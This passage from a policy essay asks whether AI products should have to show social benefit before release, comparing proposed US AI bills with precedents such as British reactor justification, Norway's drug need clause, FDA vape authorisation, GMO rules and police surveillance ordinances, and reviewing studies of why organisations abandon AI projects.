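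Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*, their Transformer newsletter briefing, that the revised bill still relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. They do not say whether it keeps the benefit test. If it does, those organisations would have to decide when a model's benefits were large enough, with no binding federal standard to guide them.

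The revised bill also leaves room for stronger state laws. The July version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, although states would generally have kept their authority over how people deploy and use AI. The revised bill would make it easier for a state to add a proper benefit test for AI products.

### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

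The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December 2026, comes closest to licensing in the ordinary sense, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the evaluation system and rely on independent organisations to do the testing.

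Making approval compulsory doesn't by itself broaden the standard for approval. Hashim and colleagues describe all three bills as ways to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, and mention no benefit test in any of them. By their description, a developer would have to convince the regulator that its model isn't dangerous, and a safe but worthless model would probably get approval.

Three months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that he wanted independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. He added that any discussion of regulation was incomplete without "serious questions" about employment, taxes and energy costs, and that he was working on major legislation in this area too.

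Schiff therefore takes the wider effects seriously but would deal with at least some of them in other laws. This is sensible if those laws can offset the harm, for instance by helping workers who lose their jobs. But the official who approves a model might never compare its benefits with its effect on employment. Even if each law worked well, it might still be nobody's job to consider whether the model was worth having overall.

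Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy are sponsoring the SAFE AI Act. They released an outline in November 2026 and a discussion draft in December. The act would require developers of frontier models to meet government safety standards. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

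In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says companies should "show they've done their homework" before wide use. Jacobs describes civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A model that merely does too little good would not meet that description. An official might consider benefits when deciding what level of danger is unacceptable, but only for a model that posed some danger.

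Two other parts of the draft could affect whether the products companies release are worthwhile. One would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer that expected to pay more in damages than it earned from a model would have a financial reason to cancel it, and no official would have to judge the model's value. But this works only for harms for which developers are liable. A program that writes a persuasive cover letter is doing what its developer and user intended, so an employer who receives the letter would probably have no claim.

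The government could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these requirements would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The requirements would give officials some control over the pace of AI development, but a limit on pace applies to safe and unsafe uses alike, so it is a poor way to separate valuable models from worthless ones.

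The differences are easier to see side by side:

| Proposal | What someone must prove | Who decides | Would a safe but worthless product pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutt's agency | The developer shows safety and efficacy | A federal agency | Yes, if it does what the developer claims |
| Malgieri and Pasquale | The provider meets five requirements | A public licensing authority | Probably, unless "appropriate" means useful |
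| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The auditor shows that it can verify adequate mitigation | The Under Secretary licenses auditors, who assess developers | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | The developer satisfies the regulator before release | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Probably |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The developer meets government safety standards | Government evaluators and the Commerce Secretary | Probably |

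### Public support as a condition

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. Its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement would lift the ban only when there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and also "strong public buy-in", a requirement that goes beyond safety.

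Anyone who wanted to build superintelligence would have to persuade both scientists and the public. Even if every scientist agreed that it was safe, people could refuse because they expected to lose their livelihoods or saw no good reason to build it. Unlike the licensing proposals, the statement would let people stop a technology because they doubted its worth.

Public support can differ from net social value. Suppose a technology would give 60 people 1 unit of benefit each and harm the other 40 by 3 units each. A majority might support it, although it would leave the group 60 units worse off. People can also misjudge how a technology will affect them, and companies that want to build it can pay for advertising. The public might also reject a technology that would have done a great deal of good.

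But public support, unlike any calculation of benefits, helps to answer the objection that nobody with rightful authority agreed to a system. This objection is particularly strong for a superintelligence because it would affect almost everyone.

The statement is only a few sentences long and does not specify how to measure public support. A government might hold a referendum, rely on opinion polls or leave the matter to its legislature. The result would also affect people in other countries, and it is unclear whether their views would count.

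The two conditions, scientific agreement on safety and public support, may overlap. In a survey of 2,000 US adults that the Future of Life Institute published around the same time, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Once scientists agreed that it was safe, the people who had been waiting for proof might provide much of the public support. Requiring public support would then add less than it seems to, unless people were also asked what they wanted the technology for.

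One advantage of the statement over licensing products individually is that it applies to a whole category. A regulator that considered cover-letter tools one at a time might approve them all, since refusing any one would change little. To avoid this, it would have to decide about the category before considering any product.

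## How have other fields judged whether a product is worth having?

In nuclear power, officials judge the category of product first. Before a company can build a new kind of reactor in Britain, a minister must decide whether that kind of reactor would do enough good to justify the radiation. Officials who approve medicines, tobacco products, genetically modified organisms and police cameras have also had to judge whether products are worth having, as have a few American courts. Some of these officials have refused millions of products, while others seem to hardly ever refuse one.

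### Radiation

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) bases its system on three principles. The first, justification, is that any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation "should do more good than harm". The second, optimisation, is that whoever is responsible should then keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors. The third is a limit on the dose any one person may receive.

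The order matters because a use of radiation can be pointless even when the dose is low. A toy with a trace of radioactive paint might never come near a dose limit. But international safety standards treat frivolous uses of radiation in toys and jewellery as unjustified, and using less paint wouldn't change that.

A physicist can measure a radiation dose but has no special authority on whether it is worth receiving. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, accepts that decisions about whether a use of radiation is justified must consider economic, social and environmental factors, and that ideas of good and harm are subjective and vary between individuals.

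Under British law, a minister decides whether a new class of practice involving ionising radiation is justified. *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2004) has the minister weigh the practice's economic, social or other benefits against the harm it may do to health. Nobody may normally start the practice until the minister has found it justified.

In July 2024 the Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, applied for a decision on a small reactor designed by Rolls-Royce SMR. Emma Reynolds, the environment secretary, approved the reactor in March 2026. She gave her reasons in the UK government's *The Secretary of State's decision as Justifying Authority on the Regulatory Justification*, which has chapters on carbon, energy supply, radiation, waste, the environment and security. She counted benefits including steady low-carbon power, less reliance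 on imported energy, and jobs, with up to 3,000 people on site at the peak of the first project. She weighed these against a small dose of radiation. The most exposed members of the public should receive less than 0.3 millisieverts a year from the reactor, while the average person in Britain receives 2.6, mostly from natural sources.

Reynolds did not reduce all this to one figure, and could hardly have done so, because nobody yet knows what the reactor's electricity will cost. She also didn't have to show that the reactor was better than the alternatives. She accepted that large reactors would probably emit less carbon per unit of electricity, but thought the difference too small to matter. To estimate net social value, she would have had to ask what the same money could do if the country spent it on large reactors, wind farms or insulation.

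A refusal would have been surprising, because the government had awarded a grant of up to £210 million for the design in 2021 and a public body had already chosen it as the preferred bidder for Britain's first small reactors. The public consultation drew 50 responses, some raising worries about cost, health and terrorism. Officials had expected to hold a second consultation, on the proposed decision, but dropped it because they thought the balance of benefits was so clear that consulting again would serve no useful purpose.

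Ministers had earlier justified several larger reactors, and no minister appears to have refused a reactor design under these regulations. The test may still have an effect, because few companies would spend years designing a reactor that the government didn't want, and so the worst proposals may never reach a minister.

Parliament still had to agree. The *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (UK Parliament, 2026), which gave effect to the decision, became law in July 2026. The process had taken two years, and the reactor still needs planning consent and environmental permits. Two years is a short time in the life of a power station, but many AI models are released and replaced in less.

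### Medicines and Norway's need clause

Drug regulators generally ask whether a medicine works and whether its benefits to patients outweigh its risks. Regulators don't always agree about the same drug. In June 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared a protein from the brain, which the agency thought reasonably likely to help patients. That December, experts at the European Medicines Agency recommended refusing the drug. They doubted that clearing the protein helped, and some patients' scans had shown swelling or bleeding in the brain. The manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024.

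Neither agency normally requires a new drug to be better than existing drugs, and a drug can often win approval by beating a placebo. Norway was stricter for about half a century. From 1941, it required drugs to be "medically justified and needed", which meant that a new drug had to meet a need that existing drugs did not, or meet a need better or more cheaply than they did.

*Less Is More* (Hobæk and Lie, 2019) traces the clause through the archives of the Norwegian health authorities. Norway began regulating manufactured drugs in 1928 because officials feared a "flood" of useless products and extravagant advertisements. Safety was not among the law's criteria, but officials gradually brought it in as part of deciding whether a drug was medically justified. Most countries started with safety, regulating after disasters such as thalidomide, which left more than 10,000 children with malformations.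 The Norwegian parliament added the word "needed" in 1938, and hardly anyone remarked on it.

The clause had its clearest effect on antibiotics. Between 1965 and 1971 Norway approved three cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics that companies were then developing in large numbers. By 1979 it had rejected at least ten more for lack of need, not for problems with safety or efficacy. A new antibiotic counted as needed only if it was clearly a better choice in some situation than every other antibiotic on the market. Officials repeatedly concluded that doctors could use penicillin instead.

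They were worried mainly about resistance. A new drug that kills many kinds of bacteria may suit each patient who takes it, but as more doctors prescribe such drugs, resistant bacteria spread to people who never took them. A trial that follows only the patients taking the drug won't detect this. The need clause let officials consider the risk of resistance before a drug went on sale and doctors got used to prescribing it.

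*Whatever happened to the Norwegian Medical Need Clause* (Brooks and Geyer, 2016) reports that Norway rejected about 40% of drug applications between 1981 and 1983. The country's medical need clause played a part in 60% of those rejections, or nearly a quarter of all applications. Officials considered need first and went no further if they found none, which saved them work and left more time for important drugs. They also reassessed each approved drug after five years. In the mid-1980s Norway had around 2,000 brands on the market, while West Germany had about 11,000.

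A doctor who wanted a drug that Norway had not approved could apply for a special licence. Officials granted 16,000 licences in 1977 and turned down very few applications. Drugs bought under these licences made up only 2.4% of national drug spending, but as much as 20% in some large hospitals. The licences made the clause tolerable to doctors, because patients with unusual illnesses could still get unapproved drugs. They also suggest that Norway was relying on its neighbours, whose looser rules kept those drugs in production.

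It is harder to say how much good the clause did. Hobæk and Lie credit it with more cautious antibiotic prescribing, which has largely lasted, and Norway has had less antibiotic resistance than most countries. But reformers were also teaching medical students, writing treatment advice and choosing drugs for hospitals, so we can't attribute all of this to the clause. Total consumption of medicines rose steadily while the clause was in force.

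The law never defined "need", and the health director left a definition out of the guidelines to give his experts discretion. Companies could complain and sometimes negotiate, for instance by cutting a price, but they couldn't appeal the substance of a decision, and one person whom Brooks and Geyer interviewed called the system a "dictatorship".

Norway dropped the clause to join the European single market, not because it had failed. European law let regulators consider only a drug's quality, safety and efficacy, so they could no longer reject a drug because it wasn't needed. The health director fought to keep the clause, but his political superiors had other priorities, and some of the people Brooks and Geyer interviewed thought the government had traded it away to protect the state's monopoly on alcohol sales. Secrecy had protected the clause from lobbying, but it also left the clause with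 few defenders, because most doctors had never been involved in running it and didn't know it was about to be dropped.

After the clause ended in 1994, the number of drugs grew fairly steadily, without the predicted surge. Prices fell over the next decade, partly because Norway also changed how it regulated them, but more drugs that closely resembled existing ones reached the market. Norway's requirements are now identical to the EU's, according to the Norwegian government's *Marketing authorisation of medicinal products*.

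Hobæk and Lie point out that hospitals still consider whether a drug is needed when they choose which drugs to stock, as do health systems and insurers when they decide what to pay for. A company can sell a drug that adds nothing, but it may struggle to get it reimbursed.

### Tobacco

American tobacco law has a test that explicitly covers people who don't use the product. Since 2009, a company has usually had to show that selling a new tobacco product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA must consider the risks and benefits to the whole population, including how likely existing users are to quit and how likely other people are to start. In practice, it weighs the benefit to smokers who switch to a less harmful product against the harm to young people who take up nicotine.

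This test is narrower than net social value because it counts only health. It excludes the pleasure an adult gets from a mango-flavoured vape and the jobs at the factory. This makes the test easier to apply, since officials can compare one change in health with another and don't have to weigh carbon emissions against cancer cases.

The law requires authorisation only for products that were not on sale by February 2007, according to the FDA's *Tobacco Products Marketing Orders*. Cigarettes that have killed people for decades therefore stay on sale, while the maker of a newer vape that is probably less harmful must justify selling it. A similar law for AI could protect the companies that got to market first.

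The Fifth Circuit's *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026) describes one refusal. NicQuid, which makes vape liquids, applied in 2020 to sell flavours including strawberry-peach and spearmint. The FDA refused in May 2024. It accepted that vapes can help smokers, but said flavours were one of the main reasons vapes were popular with young people, as many as 2.55 million of whom vaped in 2022. NicQuid offered to restrict its marketing and sales, but the FDA said such measures had not kept flavoured vapes away from teenagers before.

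The FDA also wanted evidence that flavoured vapes helped adults to give up cigarettes better than tobacco-flavoured ones did. NicQuid had submitted surveys, but no randomised trial or long-term study that compared the two. A made-up example shows why the comparison matters. Suppose a tobacco-flavoured vape would lead 100 smokers to quit and 10 teenagers to start, while a strawberry one would lead 120 smokers to quit and 60 teenagers to start. If one teenager who starts cancels out one smoker who quits:

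tobacco flavour: 100 − 10 = 90

strawberry: 120 − 60 = 60

The strawberry vape does more good than harm compared with no vape at all, but it leaves the population 30 units worse off than the tobacco-flavoured one does. The FDA therefore came close to comparing the product with its best alternative, which neither the British reactor test nor ordinary drug approval requires.

The comparison has also led to lawsuits against the FDA. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld most of the agency's reasoning on sweet flavours, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* explains. In August 2026, however, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the NicQuid refusal. It held that the FDA had turned its comparison into a binding rule for all applicants without first holding the public consultation that the law on rulemaking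 requires. The court did not find that strawberry-peach vapes were good for public health, and the FDA can adopt the rule again after consulting the public.

Congress used the word "appropriate" in its test, and the FDA had to work out what that meant for a very large number of applications. The companies could challenge each shortcut the agency took. Any regulator with a vague test could have the same trouble.

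The FDA had denied over 26 million applications for flavoured vapes by April 2025, according to the president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, cited in Good Morning America's *Unanimous Supreme Court upholds FDA block of flavored vapes*. By July 2026 it had authorised only 45 e-cigarettes and 26 nicotine pouches. But the campaign's president also said that manufacturers were flooding the market with thousands of illegal products, so a refusal often didn't keep a vape out of the shops.

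Enforcement seems to matter. In 2017 the FDA postponed its review of many vapes already on sale and let them stay on the market. By 2019 its commissioner was describing an "epidemic-level rise" in youth vaping. Youth vaping then fell from its 2019 peak as enforcement increased, although other things also changed in those years.

The law gives the FDA 180 days to decide on an application to sell a vape or nicotine pouch. Vape and pouch companies owned by Altria and R.J. Reynolds say that decisions take years, while illegal Chinese products are sold instead, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*. The FDA is being sued for being too slow. In May 2026 it announced that it would generally not prioritise action against unauthorised vapes and pouches whose applications had passed a preliminary check, and health groups sued in July. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free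 Kids' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that this check does not scientifically review a product's effect on health, and that the policy replaces approval before sale with a review afterwards.

Earlier that May, the FDA had authorised its first vapes in flavours other than tobacco and menthol, from a small company called Glas. Users must prove their age with government identification and keep the device near a paired phone, and an app periodically checks that the right person is using it. The FDA concluded that these measures would prevent most young people from using the vapes.

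*FDA's e-cigarette authorization*, an Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal, describes the benefits listed in the agency's six-page memo. Smokers who tried Glas vapes were much more likely to give up cigarettes, but the mango and blueberry flavours did not do significantly better than tobacco flavour. The FDA reasoned that they didn't have to do better, because few teenagers would use them. If the lock works, this is a fair way to apply a test that weighs good against harm. A Norwegian official applying the need clause could have refused the same vapes because they added nothing.

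The way the FDA reached its decision on Glas makes it harder to trust. The agency's memo on Juul's menthol vapes was more than 90 pages long, whereas the Glas memo didn't give the number of smokers in the company's study. A senior official had blocked an earlier authorisation of several Glas flavours in February. On the day of the announcement, the Wall Street Journal reported that President Trump had rebuked the FDA's commissioner for moving too slowly on flavoured vapes, according to Pharmacy Times (2026). Whatever the merits of the age lock, such an open-ended test gives politicians plenty of opportunity to influence the outcome.

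### Genetically modified organisms

Norway has a test of social worth for genetically modified organisms. Under its Gene Technology Act of 1993, officials who decide whether to allow the release of such an organism must give considerable weight to whether it would benefit society and promote sustainable development. This is in addition to a review of risks to health and the environment. Regulations under the act include suggested questions for the assessment, such as whether there is demand for the product, whether it would help solve a social problem, and whether it is significantly better than similar products on the market.

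These questions are close to the ones needed to judge net social value. But giving benefit "considerable weight" does not mean requiring it of every product. Norway has allowed florists to sell carnations engineered to have purple flowers, for example. Purple carnations solve no obvious social problem, but cut flowers also pose very little risk. Officials can thus require less benefit when the risk is lower, much as the FDA did with Glas.

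The EU argued for years about whether to add a test of social or economic need to the safety, quality and efficacy tests its regulators used for veterinary medicines. People called this possible test a "fourth hurdle". The dispute was most intense over bovine somatotropin (BST), a hormone that companies made with genetically modified bacteria and farmers could inject into cows to get more milk. Europe already produced more milk than it could sell and had imposed quotas on farmers. Critics asked why anyone should approve a drug to produce more of it, especially if small farms would suffer. Companies replied that no one could plan research around a test whose result depended on dairy politics.

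The EU suspended the sale and use of BST in 1990 and banned it permanently from 2000. The official reason for the permanent ban was the health and welfare of cows, since BST increased the risk of udder infections and lameness. The United States had approved the hormone in 1993. The EU never formally adopted the fourth hurdle, and it is impossible to tell from the ban how much the milk surplus influenced the decision. If it did, officials had a good reason not to say so, because the law gave them no clear way to take the surplus into account.

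From 1999 the EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops for several years without announcing a ban. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay. A government with an explicit test of social need might also have lost the case, but it would at least have had to state its reasons.

Since 2015, EU countries have been able to refuse to let a genetically modified crop be grown on their territory for reasons that include its social and economic effects, even if the EU has found it safe. Seventeen countries and parts of two others soon opted out of growing one or more of these crops. Many did so by asking the companies to leave their territory out of the application, and because the companies agreed, these governments never had to show that the crops would do too little good.

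### Police surveillance

Some American cities have given a similar decision to elected councillors. Oakland's 2018 ordinance covers technology such as cameras that read number plates. Before the city acquires or uses it, the council must find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs, that the proposal will protect civil rights and liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well. A commission of residents advises the council. As written, this is one of the best tests in any field, because it requires the council to consider non-users, harms that have no price, and the alternatives.

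Councillors seem to seldom reject a proposed technology. Nobody appears to publish a full count of the votes, so this claim rests on individual cases, most of which support it. San Diego adopted a similar ordinance in 2022. The next year, its police asked for about 500 streetlight cameras with number-plate readers, and the council approved them against the advice of the city's privacy board. In 2024 the council loosened the ordinance after officials complained that it was slow and covered too many ordinary tools. San Francisco's voters loosened their city's ordinance the same year, allowing police to try out a new technology for up to a year before the city's supervisors approve a policy for it.

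Several things push councillors towards approval. The police usually supply the estimate of benefits, and a councillor who rejects a camera may get the blame for the next unsolved murder, while nobody will ever identify the people who would have felt freer without the camera. Much of the equipment was also in use before the ordinances existed, so councillors were deciding whether to take away something that officers already relied on. The votes may still have done some good, since a department that has to publish a policy may ask for less. The firmest refusal came in the legislation itself, when San Francisco's 2019 ordinance banned the city's own departments from using face recognition and set up the test for everything else.

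### Product liability

Courts consider the question after someone has been hurt. In most American states, a person who claims that a product's design was defective must point to a reasonable alternative design that would have been safer. This test works well for a saw without a guard, but it doesn't help when a product is dangerous however well a company makes it, because the only safer option is not to make it.

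In *O'Brien v. Muskin* (1983), the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered the case of Gary O'Brien, who had dived into an above-ground swimming pool that held about three and a half feet of water. His hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom, and he hit his head. The trial judge did not let the jury consider whether the design was defective, but the Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It said a jury could find that the pool's risks outweighed its usefulness, even if nobody knew how to make a less slippery lining. The court added that the need for a product matters, and that a luxury's risks deserve less tolerance than those of something essential.

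One judge reasonably objected that juries were badly placed to judge a whole type of product. Each jury hears about one injury and sees one victim, but doesn't hear from the thousands of families who enjoyed the same kind of pool all summer. Two juries could also reach opposite verdicts on identical pools.

New Jersey's legislature limited this kind of liability in 1987. A manufacturer is now generally not liable if no practical safer design existed. A court can make an exception only if the product is extremely dangerous, has little or no usefulness, and either poses risks that ordinary users wouldn't know about or threatens serious injury to other people. So when no practical safer design existed, a manufacturer is unlikely to be liable for a product with some real use, even if the product does more harm than good.

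Maryland went through something similar with guns. In 1985 its highest court held that makers of "Saturday night specials", cheap and inaccurate handguns, could be liable to people whom criminals shot with them. The court thought the guns were useful for crime but of little use for sport, police work or self-defence. Three years later the legislature abolished this liability, but it also set up a board to decide which handguns dealers could sell in the state. The board was told to consider such things as a gun's accuracy, quality and legitimate uses. This moved the decision from juries to officials, who could make it once for each model, before anyone was shot with it.

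Few other courts have followed New Jersey. In 1998, the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, made a narrow exception for products, such as an exploding cigar, that have so little value and so much danger that no sensible person would sell them.

### Which AI products are similar?

AI companions have much in common with vapes. A companion might relieve loneliness in some adults while drawing some teenagers away from their friends. A regulator could measure much of the good and harm as changes in mental health, and could compare the product with a specific alternative, such as a version that doesn't try to prolong conversations. If the developer found a reliable way to keep children out, the regulator would face the question Glas raised, which is whether a product with little remaining risk has to do any good.

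Software that reads medical scans or teaches fractions would also be fairly easy to judge, because it has one main purpose, people already do the same job without it, and researchers can run a trial. For an AI tutor, an official could follow the Norwegian approach and ask whether pupils learn more with it than with the tutoring software schools already have. Someone would still have to check separately for harm that appears only with wide use.

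Oakland's test suits AI that public bodies buy, such as software to detect benefit fraud, because there is a single purchase to approve and the council can refuse it before officials come to depend on the system. But the department that wants the software shouldn't also be the main source of evidence about its benefits. Norway's experts, who repeatedly rejected cephalosporins, had no stake in selling them, whereas British ministers and San Diego's councillors were judging projects that their own governments had asked for.

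Cover-letter tools would be harder to restrict. Like the new antibiotics, they do damage through wide use, but in Norway antibiotics required a prescription, and a state monopoly controlled the wholesale trade. Anyone with a general chatbot can write a cover letter, so a ban on dedicated tools would achieve little. Even physical goods can be hard to keep out, and the FDA has struggled to stop illegal vapes from entering the United States through its ports.

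A general model has no single purpose to judge, so a regulator could judge a class of practice, such as AI companions for children under 16, as British ministers do with radiation. The decision would still apply when a developer released a new version, which matters if each decision takes two years. The FDA, by contrast, judged vapes one product at a time, and companies sent it applications for millions of them.

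## Who stops AI projects now, and for what reasons?

Few AI products face a test like the ones for reactors or vapes, so the organisation that builds, sells or uses a product usually decides whether to drop it. The usual reasons are that the project doesn't work, costs too much or attracts public criticism. Some organisations do refuse a project because of its purpose, but few examples are known, and companies have since reversed some of those refusals.

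### Two samples of abandoned projects

For their review of why organisations drop AI projects or never start them, Chappidi and Singh read about 160 academic papers, news stories and industry reports, and sorted the reasons they found into six categories:

- ethical concerns, such as discrimination, loss of privacy or lost jobs
- stakeholder feedback, when an organisation acts because users, employees, activists or others object
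- development challenges, such as missing data or a model that performs badly
- organisational dynamics, such as new priorities, weak support from leaders or customers who don't want the product
- resource constraints, such as too little money, time, expertise or computing power
- legal and regulatory concerns

None of these is a lack of benefit to society. The closest is probably a product that customers don't want.

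The two researchers then looked for real cases in two places. The first was the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched its records of organisations' responses for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" and found 143 entries. They removed 52, for instance because the organisation had only updated the system or later brought it back. In 85% of the remaining 91 cases, the organisation had dropped the system after deployment. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions, and discrimination and privacy were each a factor in 41.

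The second source was a survey of people who work on AI, recruited through LinkedIn, Slack, mailing lists and workshops. The 28 eligible respondents described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that went ahead but that respondents thought should have been dropped. Ethical concerns figured in only three of these 17 cases.

| Reason | Repository (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
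|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | 45 | 8 |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Development challenges | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational dynamics | 10 | 9 |
| Resource constraints | 4 | 9 |

A case can have several reasons. The paper's text gives different repository counts for four categories, most noticeably 3 instead of 10 for organisational dynamics, but the pattern is the same.

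How the researchers found their cases explains much of the difference. Systems enter the repository when somebody reports a harm or a controversy, so nearly every case comes with an ethical complaint. Reporters can find out that a hiring tool rejects women, but they usually don't know its budget. The survey respondents knew about budgets and failed tests, and could describe projects that nobody outside their organizations had heard of. But 28 volunteers don't represent a whole industry, and some may have found it easier to blame the data than to say they had been building something harmful. Neither 81 out of 91 nor 3 out of 17 is a good estimate of how often ethics stops a project.

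The survey contains no project that an organisation dropped on ethical grounds alone. All three projects with ethical concerns also had technical or practical problems. One was a chatbot to help people apply for public assistance. Its makers worried that it would misinform people or that people would rely on it too much, but the pilot also had few users and they thought development was taking too long.

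Most respondents said their organisation had no particular process for deciding whether to build a system. One respondent had warned a client that a tool for extracting details from leases might produce made-up information, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first", and the project went ahead.

### Campaigns against algorithms

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns to get an organisation to abandon an algorithm. In 24 of them, at least one organisation abandoned the algorithm. The researchers chose cases that were well documented and covered a range of fields, so these figures don't show how often such campaigns succeed.

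They describe six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. People first learn that an algorithm exists or does harm, then gather evidence and publicise it. The owner responds, decides whether to repair or abandon the system, and then has to deal with any remaining effects. The phases can repeat or happen out of order. When a user of Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, posted about its harmful advice, an executive there accused her of lying. The executive withdrew the comment after other users protested, and the association dropped the chatbot.

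Most owners who abandoned an algorithm did so by choice, though often under pressure. Oregon spent four years piloting a tool that predicted child maltreatment, then decided to halt it two weeks after a critical Associated Press story. Courts could overrule unwilling owners, but that took years. After an algorithm cut people's home care in Idaho, their lawyers spent 2,000 hours on the case and over $40,000 on experts.

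Consumer products were stopped sooner than systems that governments and other organisations used on people, who often didn't know that an algorithm was involved. This suggests that publicity protects customers better than it protects non-users.

Some of the campaigns objected to a system's purpose. Tenants in a Brooklyn apartment complex fought their landlord's plan to install face recognition at the entrance, and the landlord dropped the plan in 2019. A more accurate system would not have satisfied tenants who didn't want their landlord to track them. Johnson and colleagues found that critics sometimes won by challenging an owner's stated reason for wanting an algorithm, such as the claim that surveillance makes people safe. That is harder when the owner never states its reason clearly.

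Even a successful campaign may only move a product elsewhere. PredPol sold software that predicted where crimes would happen. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, the company renamed itself Geolitica. It still had contracts in other cities, and another police technology company later bought some of its intellectual property.

Few owners explained why they had abandoned an algorithm, and those who did often mentioned harm. Johnson and colleagues, who relied on public sources, suspect that shareholders and financial forecasts also influenced these decisions. A company losing money on a criticised product has an obvious reason to say it dropped the product in response to the criticism.

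### Inside public agencies

Interviews can get closer to the real reasons. For *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people at three US agencies, including directors, developers and frontline staff. They approached 19 agencies, so the three that took part may be unusually open about their decisions.

One agency had built a tool that gave risk scores to reports of possible child maltreatment, but never used it because a director objected. Child services had once been called in on the director's family, and the director, who was from a minority and had been a teenage parent, doubted that the algorithm would have helped. A manager of the developers thought this was a mistake, since the tool would have rated the family as extremely low risk. But how the tool would score one family doesn't settle whether an agency should score families at all.

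A researcher at one of the agencies had spent years asking whom the tools were for. In the researcher's experience, agencies chose outcomes that mattered to themselves rather than to the people they served. "People are tired of me saying, 'This seems to be all about us,'" the researcher said. Frontline workers expected a new tool to mean more data entry, while managers tended to think the workers had misunderstood AI. Managers who dismiss the extra work as a misunderstanding will overlook one of the tool's drawbacks.

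Agencies that buy software may have no way to judge it. One city's tool for rating road conditions turned out to favour repairs in its wealthiest neighbourhoods. When officials asked the vendor to explain the scores, it refused because the information was proprietary. Leon, Eslami and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities and found that old purchasing rules and habits determine which AI a city buys and who has a say.

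The director's objection is one of the clearest examples of someone stopping a project because of its purpose, but it depended on who was director. Kawakami and colleagues report that leaders of the same agency, at different times, have disagreed about whether AI tools are worth having. Government impact assessments are partly meant to make someone ask the director's question every time.

### Google's principles

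Google published its AI Principles in 2018 after an outcry over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It also decided not to renew its contract for the project (EPIC, *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use*, 2025). In the principles, Google promised to proceed only where "the overall likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides", taking account of a broad range of social and economic factors. Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk also mentions benefits, but Google's promise covered ordinary products and required the benefits to exceed the risks by a substantial margin.

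Google also listed four kinds of technology it would not pursue: those likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights. Only the first had an exception, for cases where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, so weapons were ruled out however useful they might be.

The principles led Google to give up business. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit them, although it also lacked some of the required security certifications. Two years later a financial firm asked Google for help deciding whom to lend to. Google thought AI credit scoring could become a market worth billions of dollars a year, according to *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters story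 published by Euronews. But a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the deal, because a system trained on past lending could repeat past discrimination. Another panel held back new services that read emotions, partly because of the cultural differences that the EU later cited in its ban.

The last two refusals had less to do with the product's purpose than the first did. Google told its sales staff that it hoped to develop credit applications someday, once research on bias had advanced enough. It objected only to making loan decisions unfairly. The doubt about reading emotions is at least partly about whether the product works.

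In February 2025 Google revised its *AI Principles* and removed the list of technologies it would not pursue. It argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to support national security. Google kept the comparison of benefits and risks, now under the heading "Bold innovation", and it was still there in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Deploy models where benefits outweigh risks*. The principles still mention human rights, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the reference "almost meaningless".

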